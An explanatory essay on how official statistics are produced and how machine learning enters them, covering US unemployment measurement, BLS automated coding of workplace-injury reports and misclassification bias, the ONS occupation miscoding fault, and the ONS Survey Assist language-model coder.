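# Protecting the integrity of official statistics when AI produces the numbers

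## How an official figure is made, and what can go wrong

Official statistics are the figures that public bodies, called statistical offices, publish about a country's people and economy, such as the unemployment rate, the inflation rate and the number of people in poverty. The United States has sixteen federal statistical offices, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau. The main one in the United Kingdom is the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Some of their figures directly affect how much public money people and places receive. The White House's Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates federal statistics, cites two examples from the American Economic Association in the preamble to a regulation (OMB, 2024). The consumer price index sets the cost-of-living increase for more than 65 million Social Security beneficiaries, and a Census Bureau survey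 guides how more than $400 billion a year is divided among states and localities.

For most of the twentieth century, statistical offices produced official figures by asking people questions and adding up the answers under published rules. They gradually began using models, which are formulas that predict one value from others, mostly to fill gaps and to produce figures for small areas. More recently they have added machine learning, in which a program works out the formula from examples. These programs sort written answers into categories, estimate values that nobody collected and generate artificial records. The US unemployment rate is a good example because producing it involves most of the steps where a model can be used.

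### From a list of addresses to a rate

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Before the 1930s nobody ran such a survey, and during the Depression researchers published widely conflicting estimates of unemployment. In 1940 the Work Projects Administration, a federal jobs agency, began surveying a sample of households every month.

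*Current Population Survey*, a 2018 chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, describes how the survey's sample of addresses is drawn. The Census Bureau divides the country into 1,987 areas, each a county or a few neighboring counties. It automatically includes 506 of them, mostly the largest. It sorts the rest into 346 groups of similar areas and draws one area from each group, with a chance proportional to its population. Then it draws households within the chosen areas. If an area had a 1-in-10 chance of selection and the state's target is one household in 3,000, the Bureau draws one household in 300 there, because 1/10 × 1/300 = 1/3,000. This produces a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A chosen household answers for four months, rests for eight and answers for four more, so three quarters of the sample carries over from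 one month to the next.

Interviewers then ask, by telephone or in person, what each member of the household did in one particular week, usually the one that includes the 12th. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* (2015), a computer classifies each person by applying fixed definitions to the answers. Interviewers neither ask people whether they are unemployed nor decide it themselves. Someone with no job who answered a job advertisement in the past four weeks and could have started work last week is unemployed, while someone who only read the advertisements is outside the labor force. The definitions are public, and anyone who applies them to the same answers will reach the same result.

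People also describe their work in their own words, and the Census Bureau assigns each description to a standard occupation and a standard industry. When a computer does this, it is called automated coding. Coding errors don't change the headline unemployment rate, but they affect figures for particular occupations or industries, such as those for unemployed construction workers.

The Census Bureau then adjusts for missing answers. If a whole household fails to answer, the Bureau spreads its weight over households that did. If someone skips a single question, the Bureau imputes the answer, meaning that it fills in an estimated value. The Bureau's *Imputation of Unreported Data Items* describes the methods. The Bureau's programs first try to infer the answer from the rest of the person's record or from other members of the household. For most questions about work, they can also carry forward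 last month's answer. If these methods don't work, they use a "hot deck", which copies the answer of a similar person. In the Bureau's example, a 64-year-old white man who leaves a question blank receives the most recent answer from a non-Black man over 25. The Bureau sorts the file by geography first, so that a missing answer in Maryland is not filled with a Californian's.

Weighting makes the survey's sample represent the whole population. According to the BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. The agencies adjust the weights until the sample matches separate population estimates by age, sex, race, ethnicity and state, so errors in those estimates carry over into the survey's results. *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the Government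 Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reports that the survey understated the 2024 population by 2.9 million, probably because the Census Bureau's projections missed recent immigrants. As a result, the count of employed people was too low. The unemployment rate hardly changed, because the error reduced the number of unemployed people and the size of the labor force by similar proportions.

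Finally, the BLS removes regular seasonal swings, such as the rise in students looking for work every June, and publishes the figures on a date announced in advance. Once a year it recalculates the seasonal factors, which can change up to five years of published seasonally adjusted figures. Such changes are called revisions.

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and nobody conducted the October interviews for the Current Population Survey. A forecasting model could have supplied a plausible October rate, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics printed a dash instead. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* states that no October estimates exist.

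### The error that the margin leaves out

Total survey error is the full difference between a published estimate and the true value. Statisticians usually divide it into five components. Sampling error arises because a different draw of addresses would have given a slightly different rate. Coverage error arises when part of the population has no chance of being sampled; since late 2017, this survey has left out college dormitories to save money. Nonresponse error comes from households that refuse or are never home, if they differ from those that answer. Measurement error is a wrong answer, as when someone with a few hours of gig work does not think to mention it. Processing error is any error the office adds afterwards, such as a wrong occupation code or a bad imputation.

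Sampling error is the only component of error with a published number. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* explains that a reported rate of 4.3% means there is a 90% probability that the rate is between 4.0% and 4.6%. That range assumes the other four components are zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its handbook that "the full extent of nonsampling error is unknown."

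To compare the two kinds of trouble, statisticians use the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over all the samples an office might have drawn. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. Bias is how far the estimate is from the true value on average. A larger sample reduces variance but not bias.

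Suppose the true unemployment rate is 5%, and 80% of people with jobs answer the survey but only 60% of the unemployed do. If the office approaches 1,000 people in the labor force, 760 of the 950 with jobs answer, as do 30 of the 50 who are unemployed. The estimated unemployment rate is then 30 out of 790, or 3.8%. This is about 1.2 percentage points too low, and approaching more people would not reduce the bias.

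| Survey | Variance | Bias² | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 answers, everyone equally likely to respond | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 | 1.0 point |
| 500 answers, the unemployed respond less | 0.731 | 1.446 | 2.177 | 1.5 points |
| 50,000 answers, the unemployed respond less | 0.007 | 1.446 | 1.453 | 1.2 points |

The survey with 500 unbiased answers gives a better estimate than the one with 50,000 biased answers. The larger survey is also more misleading, because its 90% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 3.9% and the true value is far outside that range.

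Response to the survey behind the unemployment rate fell from 87% in 2015 to 69% in 2025, GAO found, and reached a record low of 64.0% in November 2025. The loss of precision is easy to calculate, but bias is harder to measure. In April 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) relaxed its precision standard, so the survey now has to detect a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.2. BLS cautions that a low response rate is poor evidence of bias, because the households that drop out may resemble those that stay. The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but they stop at 2021.

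### What a probability sample buys, and where a model enters

Statistical offices came to trust probability samples in the middle of the twentieth century. *The Future of National Statistical Organisations* (Rahman, 2025) credits large surveys of unemployment, housing and public health, which showed that the method was cheap and efficient, and international bodies that spread it. I think the method also had a political attraction, judging by how it works. The households are chosen at random, so a minister who dislikes the rate cannot complain that a statistician picked them.

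A design-based estimate relies only on the random selection of the sample. A household with a 1-in-3,000 chance of selection counts for 3,000 households, and the margin of error follows from the known chances of selection, without assumptions about the population.

A model-based estimate depends on the model being right, because the model supplies values that nobody observed. State unemployment rates are one example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that a survey of 60,000 households is too small to give a reliable monthly figure for each state, so it uses models that combine the survey with payroll data and unemployment insurance records. It then makes the state figures add up to the national total. That catches an error shared by all the states, but it would miss one that puts too many unemployed people in Ohio and too few in Texas.

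To make a model-assisted estimate, the office corrects a model's predictions with a probability sample. Suppose it uses tax records to predict whether each adult has a job, and also interviews a random sample of the same adults. If the predictions overstate employment by two percentage points among the people interviewed, the office subtracts two points from the overall estimate. A bad model makes the result noisier but adds no lasting bias.

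All of this assumes that the people in the sample answer. When 31% of households do not, the office has to assume that they resemble the households that did, within whatever groups its weights distinguish. That assumption is a model, so even the national rate is no longer purely design-based, and a model-assisted estimate built on the same sample has the same weakness. Machine learning therefore adds to an existing dependence on models, and it mainly makes the assumption harder for an outsider to challenge. An office can describe a hot deck in one sentence, and a critic can argue that age, race and sex are the wrong traits to match on. Nobody can argue that way with a neural network's millions of learned numbers, so the critic has to test its results instead.

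How to test them depends on where the model enters:

- **Measurement.** A program reads a job title and picks a code, or a language model answers questions in place of a person. For coding, an office can compare the program with a gold-standard sample, a set of cases that experts have coded with great care. It has to repeat the comparison, because language and jobs change and a program's past accuracy becomes a poor guide; this is drift.
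- **Gap filling.** A model imputes missing answers. The true answers are missing by definition, so the check usually has to wait for a benchmark, a fuller source that arrives later.
- **Estimation.** A model produces figures for places or months with too few interviews. Here too the office needs a benchmark, or a probability sample large enough to correct the predictions.
- **Release.** The office alters the data or publishes synthetic data, which are artificial records drawn from a model of the real ones, to protect the people who answered. Staff can compare the two versions. Outsiders normally cannot.

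The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) already faces this kind of measurement problem without AI. It wants to let households answer the survey behind the unemployment rate online, but people may answer a question on a screen differently from the same question asked by an interviewer. If the rate then jumped, nobody could tell whether the economy or the questionnaire had caused it. BLS therefore proposes to run a second survey of about 40,000 eligible households alongside the official one for roughly 18 months, as part of a plan that would cost about $60 million a year. With two months of data, the comparison could detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points. It could still miss errors larger than 0.1 points, and two experts GAO interviewed said some financial traders act on changes of that size. An office that replaces interviewers or coders with a machine-learning system needs the same kind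 of comparison.

### Who may decide

Someone has to choose the definitions, models and release date for an official figure, and the government has an interest in each choice. Statistical independence is the freedom of a statistical office to make these choices without political direction. Several texts protect it, and they differ more in enforcement than in aim.

The most general standard is the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Its ten principles, which no court or inspector enforces, call for impartial statistics, equal access for all users, and methods that statisticians choose on professional grounds. Statistical offices must keep individual answers confidential, and they may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures.

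The European Statistics Code of Practice has sixteen principles, beginning with professional independence. Reviewers from outside a country examine its statistical office and publish recommendations. A binding EU regulation of 2009, since amended, supports the Code and gives the head of each national office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. Governments may not remove that person for reasons that compromise professional independence. The EU can also fine a member state for misreporting its debt or deficit, and in 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million over figures from the region of Valencia. It cannot impose such fines for misreported unemployment or price figures.

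The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics, which has its legal basis in a 2007 act of Parliament, covers the trustworthiness, quality and value of statistics. It gives an organization's lead statistician authority over methods and release dates. A separate regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, checks compliance and can criticize an office in public or withdraw a figure's official accreditation. An office can still publish a figure that has lost accreditation, as the ONS has done with the Retail Prices Index since 2013.

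The American rules began as guidance in OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, which gave statistical offices four responsibilities: to produce relevant and timely information, be credible and accurate, be objective, and protect respondents' confidentiality. Congress later made these responsibilities law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) recounts, and OMB's 2024 regulation sets out what the departments that house the offices must do to support them. Under the regulation, an office decides its own methods, the content of its products and when to release them. Its parent department may not require outside clearance of that content, and department staff may not comment on the data before release. The office must use transparent and reproducible methods as far as is feasible. It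 also sets the requirements for the information technology it uses, which would matter if a department bought a language model for it. Offices have since begun to write separate rules for AI.

The regulation provides for little enforcement. Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, may not begin their compliance reviews until December 10, 2026. They report the results of each review to the department, the office, Congress and the chief statistician of the United States, an OMB official, and make recommendations if they find a fault. The regulation sets no penalty for a department that ignores the recommendations.

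December 10 is also the deadline for departments to change any rules that hinder their statistical offices. In the Data Foundation's *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*, an account of a panel held a year after the rule became final, Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician, said that nobody had moved to repeal it. She was worried about inaction, and there was already some reason to be. The regulation requires a department to let its statistical office set up and run advisory groups, subject to other law. In February 2025, two months after the rule took effect, the Departments of Labor and Commerce abolished three committees that advised the BLS, following an executive order. GAO found more than a year later that the agency had no plan to replace the advice. The regulation also has a large gap in that it does not limit a president's power to dismiss the head of a statistical office.

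## Machine coding of workplace injuries in the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used machine learning since 2014 to code reports of workplace injuries. This is one of the longest-running uses of machine learning in official statistics, and bureau staff have published several tests of how well it works.

The reports come from the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, an annual survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned a probability sample of about 228,800 workplaces for 2025, according to its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. Employers answer from the injury logs that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires them to keep. The latest total is 2.4 million cases in private industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Workplace Injuries, Illnesses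 Fall 3% in 2025* (2026). Employers count these cases themselves, so a coding error cannot change the total.

Detailed injury statistics depend on coding. Employers write a short description of each case that leads to days off work or, since 2021, to a transfer or lighter duties. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives a typical example. A registered nurse was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and the nurse strained their lower back trying to catch her. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives each case up to six codes. This one has five: occupation (registered nurse), nature of injury (strain), part of body (lower back), event (overexertion in catching) and source (patient). The sixth, secondary source, does not apply. OSHA uses the resulting figures to help judge whether its enforcement reduces injuries, and insurers and makers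 of safety equipment also use them, according to *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a 2020 chapter of the BLS methods handbook.

Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* estimates that the first round of coding by hand takes 25,000 hours a year for about 300,000 cases, or five minutes each. Coders choose among about 800 occupations and 1,400 sources of injury. Fixed rules, such as giving the janitor code to any job title that contains "janitor", miss many cases. In the 2011 survey, more than 80% of the 10,325 cases among janitors and cleaners had job titles that contained neither word. The Census Bureau once spent 192 person-months writing rules to code industries and occupations, and a machine-learning program that took four person-months to build did better.

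### How the program chooses a code

The first program used logistic regression, a formula that holds a number, called a weight, for each pairing of a word with a code. To code a new case, it adds up the weights of the words in the report and turns the sums into probabilities:

probability of a code = exp(sum of that code's weights) / total of the same quantity over all codes

In training, a computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the codes that people gave to past cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (Measure, 2013) gives a simplified example with three possible codes. The job title "assistant mechanic" gets probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, and the program picks the most probable code.

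BLS accepts the program's code only if its probability exceeds a threshold, and leaves the other cases to people. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how to set the threshold. Staff try successive values between 0 and 100%. At each value, they take the program's code for the cases above it and the human code for the cases below it, and compare the combined result with a gold-standard sample. They choose the threshold that gives the best overall quality. This works because the probabilities are roughly accurate, so a code that the program gives an 80% chance is right about 80% of the time.

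Logistic regression has trouble with spelling and word order. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh 2024) gives the examples of "lansaper", a misspelling of landscaper, and of the difference between a man falling on a car and a car falling on a man. In 2018 BLS switched to a neural network that builds a representation of each word from its letters, so that a misspelling is represented similarly to the correct word. The network then processes the words in order and assigns all six codes together. In 2021 BLS moved to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It took a model that others had trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on its own cases.

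The share of codes that the program assigns has grown with each change of model, with two interruptions. The figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). The last column is the simple average across the six types of code.

| Survey year | Model | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
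| 2014 | Logistic regression | 26% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2016 | Logistic regression | 75% | 70% | 14% | 42% |
| 2018 | Neural network | 86% | 94% | 59% | 68% |
| 2019 | Neural network | 90% | 94% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | Neural network | 65% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2022 | Transformer | 83% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | Transformer | 89% | 72% | 81% | 81% |

Covid caused the fall in 2020. Employers recorded 544,600 illnesses that year (Gelman 2026, *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*), and the program had been trained on data from before the disease existed. The threshold protects against unfamiliar cases only if the program assigns them lower probabilities, and BLS did not rely on that. According to its *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, BLS sent every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders because the disease was new and cases were common. This rule is crude, since it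 would miss a report saying only that a nurse had tested positive, but it is easy to understand. Once people had coded enough Covid cases, BLS added them to the training data and let the program code new ones.

The fall in 2023 came from a new version of the injury classification. BLS had to translate its old training cases into the new codes, and some cases had no clear equivalent. The program's share of nature-of-injury codes fell from 95% to 72%, while its share of occupation codes, which follow a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might force a temporary return to manual coding. People coded far more cases than the year before, but the program, trained on labels that BLS knew were imperfect, still assigned four fifths of the codes.

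### Tests against human coders

In the first published test, Measure trained several models on 260,000 cases from the 2011 survey and tested them on 1,000 others. Three trained coders recoded each of the 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes. The human coders matched the original occupation code 64.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for one of the models, a logistic regression. The logistic regression also matched the original codes more often than the human coders on the other four types of code, by between one and four percentage points.

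This test favors the model because it treats the original human codes as correct. The model was trained on codes produced by the same process, so it was marked right when it repeated that process's mistakes, and a recoder who corrected one was marked wrong.

The 2017 test fixed this with a gold-standard sample. BLS again took 1,000 cases from 2011, hid the original codes and gave each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it independently. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. The test compared these gold-standard codes with the ones BLS had originally assigned by hand, including all its usual reviews, and with those from the logistic regression and the neural network. Both models had trained on about 1.3 million other cases from 2011 to 2015.

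| Percentage correct | Original human codes | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | no model | 85.0 |

The neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process and 24% fewer than the logistic regression. This is good evidence that it codes the average case better than the people it replaced. With 1,000 cases, each error rate has a margin of error of at most about three percentage points, and the network's lead over the manual process is larger than that on every code.

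The test is weaker evidence of how the program does in later years, because the test cases came from a year that was also in the training data. It is also weaker evidence on rare injuries, which hardly affect the percentage correct. Measure therefore also reported a score that gives every code equal weight and counts both missed cases and false ones. On nature of injury, the network scored 54 out of 100, against 91% for plain accuracy, and people scored 38. The score is noisy because many codes turn up only once or twice in 1,000 cases.

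### Learning from coders who disagree

The experts who recoded the gold-standard cases agreed with each other only 70.4% of the time, on average. Two coders working separately agree whenever both are right, so if they are equally skilled, each is right at most about 84% of the time (0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70). Some disagreement is unavoidable. Measure gives the example of a worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic", when the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics.

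A program that learns from such coders can still do better than they do. Suppose that coders get a certain phrase right 70% of the time and scatter their mistakes over many codes. The program learns to pick the most common code, which is the right one, every time. This probably explains much of how the neural network beat the people it had learned from. But if most coders share a mistake, the program will make it every time.

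Coding cases automatically above a probability threshold can change published counts even when the injuries themselves have not changed. Suppose 1,000 injured workers have the title "firefighter/paramedic", and human coders classify 800 as firefighters and 200 as paramedics. A program trained on those codes gives "firefighter" a probability of 80%. If the threshold is 75%, it codes all 1,000 as firefighters, and the count of injured paramedics falls by 200. If firefighter is the right code for that title, the program has removed 200 errors, and if paramedic is right, it has added 200. A gold-standard sample with enough of these cases can show which code is right, but the 80% probability can't, because it reflects only what past coders chose.

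The supply of human labels also shrinks as the program assigns more of the codes. Some of the codes in the 2017 training data already came from the earlier program, with staff reviewing them. By 2022 people were assigning only about 8% of codes, mostly in cases where the program's confidence was low. If BLS trains new models mainly on the program's past output, any mistake that reviewers miss will be used as a correct example. BLS can avoid this by having people code a random sample of cases from scratch each year.

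The transformer may also inherit biases from the unfiltered internet text used in its original training. Oh lists these possible biases as a current challenge and measuring them as future work.

### Why an accurate program can give a wrong count

Most users of the survey want a count, such as the number of amputations or heat illnesses, rather than the codes for individual cases. The count can be right even if many codes are wrong, as long as the program wrongly adds as many cases as it misses. Misclassification bias is the error in the count when these mistakes don't cancel out.

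Take 10,000 cases, of which 100 involve a rare injury. The program catches 90% of the rare injuries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A table of true categories against assigned ones, called a confusion matrix, shows the result:

| | Program says rare injury | Program says other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly the rare injury | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly something else | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

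The program codes 9,891 of the 10,000 cases correctly, so it is 98.9% accurate, but it reports 189 cases of the rare injury when there are 100. A program that never flagged the injury would be 99% accurate.

In general, let π be the true share of cases with the injury, p the share of those cases that the program catches, and q the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. The share it reports, r, is then on average

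r = pπ + q(1 − π)

and the bias is

r − π = q(1 − π) − (1 − p)π

which is the false flags minus the missed cases. In the example that is 99 − 10 = 89 cases too many. The bias is zero only when π = q / (q + 1 − p), which here is about 9%. The same program would give the right count if 909 of the 10,000 cases involved the injury, and it would give too low a count for anything more common than that. Programs of this kind tend to overstate rare categories, because a small error rate applies to a very large number of other cases.

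The bias also distorts trends. If the true number of rare injuries doubles to 200, the program catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800 cases. The reported total rises to 278, an increase of only 47%, because the number of false flags stays almost constant.

People cause misclassification bias too, and the 2017 test suggests that BLS's manual coders made more errors than the program. But many coders in different regions make varied mistakes, some of which cancel, while a single program makes the same mistake across the whole country. Choosing the threshold that gives the most correct codes overall does not solve the problem, because that threshold may not balance false flags and missed cases for any particular injury.

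### Correcting the count

If the office knows p and q, it can solve the equation for the true share:

π = (r − q) / (p − q)

With 189 reported cases, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.01, or 100 real cases. With 278, it gives 200. Statisticians call this the misclassification estimator. An alternative, the calibration estimator, starts from the program's output. In the example, 90 of the 189 flagged cases are real, as are 10 of the 9,811 unflagged cases. The office multiplies the number of cases in each group by the share that are real and adds the results.

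Quinten Meertens compared such methods for the Dutch statistical office. In CBS's *Quinten Meertens’ breakthrough in how we think about bias*, he recommends the calibration estimator for a figure that an office produces once and, under certain conditions, the misclassification estimator for a series over time. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) studies both when the true share of a category changes. The choice matters because, when the injury in the example becomes more common, a larger share of the flagged cases is real, so the old proportions no longer hold, while the rates p and q can stay the same.

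They don't always stay the same, though. Here is what happens in the example if the office keeps using the rates it measured in the first year:

| What changes | True cases | Reported | After the misclassification estimator | After the calibration estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 189 | 100 | 100 |
| True cases double | 200 | 278 | 200 | 142 |
| False flags rise from 1% to 1.5% | 100 | 239 | 156 | 124 |
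| A better model halves false flags to 0.5% | 100 | 140 | 44 | 76 |

In the third row, the number of injuries has not changed, but employers may have started to describe a common injury in words that confuse the program. The corrected figures rise by 56% or 24%, depending on the estimator. In the fourth row, the office has improved its software, and workplaces appear much safer as a result. The uncorrected count and the calibration estimator's figure both fall by about a quarter, and the misclassification estimator's figure falls by more than half. An office therefore has to measure the error rates again whenever it changes the model, in addition to checking regularly for drift.

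The correction also fails when error rates differ between groups. Suppose the 10,000 cases come equally from two industries, each with 50 true cases, and the program wrongly flags 0.5% of the other cases in the first industry and 1.5% in the second. The average is still 1%, and the corrected total is still 100. But if the office uses the average rate to correct each industry's count, it gets 22 cases in the first and 78 in the second, so the second looks three and a half times as dangerous. This matters for BLS because much of the survey's value lies in comparing industries and occupations.

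Even when the error rates are stable, the office has to estimate them from a sample. A random gold-standard sample of 1,000 cases, the size BLS used, would contain about 10 of the rare injuries and 990 other cases. The program would wrongly flag about 10 of the 990, but by chance it could easily flag 4 or 16. With 4, the corrected count would be about 165, and with 16 it would be about 30. The correction is still worth making here, because the corrected count is typically off by about 40 cases and the uncorrected count is off by about 90. If the uncorrected count had been off by only 20, the correction would have made the figure worse.

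The obvious remedy is a larger sample. If three experts each took five minutes to code each of 10,000 cases, the work would take 2,500 hours, a tenth of the time BLS once devoted to coding each year. That sample would still be too small to correct every code, because a full confusion matrix for 1,400 sources of injury has nearly two million cells. An office could correct broad groups and a few important injuries but would have to leave the rest uncorrected. Meertens (2021), in *Misclassification bias in statistical learning*, concludes that official statistics can use these methods as long as the office adequately corrects the bias. In its public account of the injury program, BLS describes the threshold and the training but mentions no such correction.

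### Who can check the counts, and who can change them

In 2020 BLS instructed staff in its handbook to review every code the program assigned, and Measure recommended holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the program on it. The staff review is less demanding than the gold-standard test because reviewers start from the code the program has filled in and may be inclined to accept it, while the experts in the test worked without seeing the earlier codes.

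Outsiders now have less information about the coding system than they once did. BLS published the source code of the neural network it used from 2018 to 2020, but Oh said in 2024 that it could not yet share the trained transformer outside the agency. In its supporting statement for the 2025 survey, BLS still cited the 2017 paper as its reference on automated coding, although that paper tests a type of model BLS stopped using in 2021. The handbook lists the years in which a new classification broke the series, so that users know not to compare figures across them. Its timeline omits the introduction of machine coding in 2014 and the new model in 2018, although either could have shifted the counts of particular injuries.

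Employers have the most direct influence on the figures, because they decide which cases to record and write the descriptions that the program codes. Better coding cannot recover cases that employers never report. When BLS matched the survey against workers' compensation records in several states, it found that the survey had missed some injuries, and interviews suggested that employers often misunderstood the recording rules.

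Someone inside the government could change an injury count without altering any reports, by choosing a different threshold or retraining the model. OMB's 2024 regulation gives those choices to BLS rather than the Department of Labor, which also houses OSHA and so has an interest in figures that help to judge OSHA's work. The department's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the injury program as deployed and not "high impact". That is reasonable if impact means a decision about an individual, since no worker's benefits depend on the assigned code, but it does not account for the decisions that regulators and insurers base on the totals.

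## Occupation coding in the United Kingdom, from a software fault to a language model

Coding can go badly wrong without machine learning. On July 18, 2022, the ONS announced that it had been assigning some people in its surveys to the wrong occupations. The errors began in January 2021, when the Labour Force Survey, the UK's counterpart to the Current Population Survey, moved from the 2010 to the 2020 version of the national occupational classification.

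According to ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data in Office for National Statistics* (2022), the fault concerned the index that links job titles to codes. Each entry has a job title, a term for the industry and some additional information. Two entries read "accountant, financial, coal mine", and one adds "qualified". They lead to occupations in different parts of the classification, so a coding process that mishandles the additional information can give a qualified accountant the code for an unqualified one. The wrong code is still a valid one, so nothing in that person's record looks odd. Eighteen months passed between the first errors and the announcement.

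### Half of all occupations, and almost no change in the totals

The 2020 classification has 412 detailed occupations, each with a four-digit code. The first digit places the occupation in one of nine broad groups, such as professionals. The ONS assessed the damage at both levels.

For the detailed occupations, staff collected index entries that differed only in their additional information. They dropped the sets in which every entry led to the same code, because a mistake there would not affect the result. The survey interviews the same people in successive quarters, so staff could then compare the code a person received at the end of 2020, under the old classification, with the one they received in early 2021. The ONS rated 209 of the 412 occupations "high impact", meaning that the fault could have affected more than half of their cases. It rated 90 as moderate (5% to 50%) and 113 as low.

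For the broad groups, staff looked at people who had been in the same job for at least a year. If one of them changed group between the two quarters, and the new classification had not moved their occupation, the fault was the likely cause. The ONS added up these moves and estimated that correcting the errors would change the size of the groups by between −0.2% (associate professionals) and +0.3% (professionals).

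These findings are compatible. A "high impact" rating is based on everyone the fault could have affected, and the ONS thinks most of them received the right code anyway. Most of the others were probably coded to a similar job in the same broad group. Suppose 600 people have one kind of sales job and 400 have another, and the fault codes 120 of the first group as the second. The first count falls by 20% and the second rises by 30%, but the total is still 1,000 sales workers. Errors between broad groups also partly cancel, so little misclassification bias remains at that level.

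The ONS also found that workers in the high-impact occupations closely resembled all workers in age, sex, ethnicity and region, and concluded that the error should cause no overall bias. I don't find this very reassuring, because half of all occupations were rated high impact. The two groups therefore overlap heavily and would look alike even if the miscoded people were unusual.

### The repair and the visa list

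The ONS decided to recode the occupations of everyone interviewed from January 2021 to September 2022, partly by program and partly by hand. The recoding covered main jobs, second jobs, previous jobs and redundancies, as well as the measure of social class that the ONS derives from occupation. The ONS aimed to publish in spring 2023 but postponed the release from May 3 to June 13 and then to July 11, each time to allow for more analysis and quality checks (ONS, 2023). Users waited almost a year after the announcement for corrected data.

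One of those users was the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government on immigration. The Home Office had asked it to review the shortage occupation list, a list of jobs for which employers could sponsor migrants while paying 80% of the usual going rate. The list names detailed occupations, so the committee could not rely on the steady totals for broad groups. According to Civil Service World's *Home Office delays job market review over data hiccup* (2022), the committee's chair, Brian Bell, wrote that the committee could not have "any confidence in this data" and would miss the March 2023 deadline. He offered to use the 2010 codes, which he considered a poor guide to the labor market after the pandemic, or to wait for the ONS.

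Kevin Foster, the immigration minister, replied that he would rather have the corrected data, but he set an absolute deadline of June 2023 because a later report would delay any rule change from autumn 2023 to spring 2024. If the committee had to fall back on the old codes, he wanted industries to fill the gap with "strong evidence" of their own. He had commissioned the review hoping to stop the list from depending on "which sector voices shout the loudest", but a shortage of official data makes that dependence more likely. The corrected data came out in July, after his deadline.

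### From a typed answer to an industry code

In the Labour Force Survey, an interviewer can ask for more detail when someone describes their job vaguely. The ONS plans to replace this survey with the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which most people will complete online. They will type a few words, and a program will code the answer as typed. In July 2025 the ONS said it was working on several remedies, including a better version of that program, which combines fixed rules with machine learning; a question that suggests entries as people type; and an AI tool called Survey Assist.

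ONS's *Survey Assist*, the official transparency record for the tool, dates from October 2025. It describes the following process for industry codes, with occupation codes to come later:

1. The program checks whether the answer matches the official index directly. "Primary school" does, and receives its code at once. "School" does not.
2. If there is no match, the program searches the index for the entries closest in meaning to the answer and makes a shortlist of candidate codes.
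3. A large language model compares the candidates with the answer and judges whether it needs more information. If it does, it writes follow-up questions for the respondent. The prototype asks one open question and one closed question.
4. The model uses the original answer and the replies to choose the final code. In testing, the program also shows the code it would have given without the follow-up.

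The search in the second step is called retrieval. A smaller model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then scores each index entry against the answer with the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. Comparing spelling instead can give two different jobs a higher score than two names for the same job. *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database* (Beckhusen, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a word-matching score rates "lawyer" and "attorney" at 29 out of 100, and "paralegal" and "paramedic" at 56.

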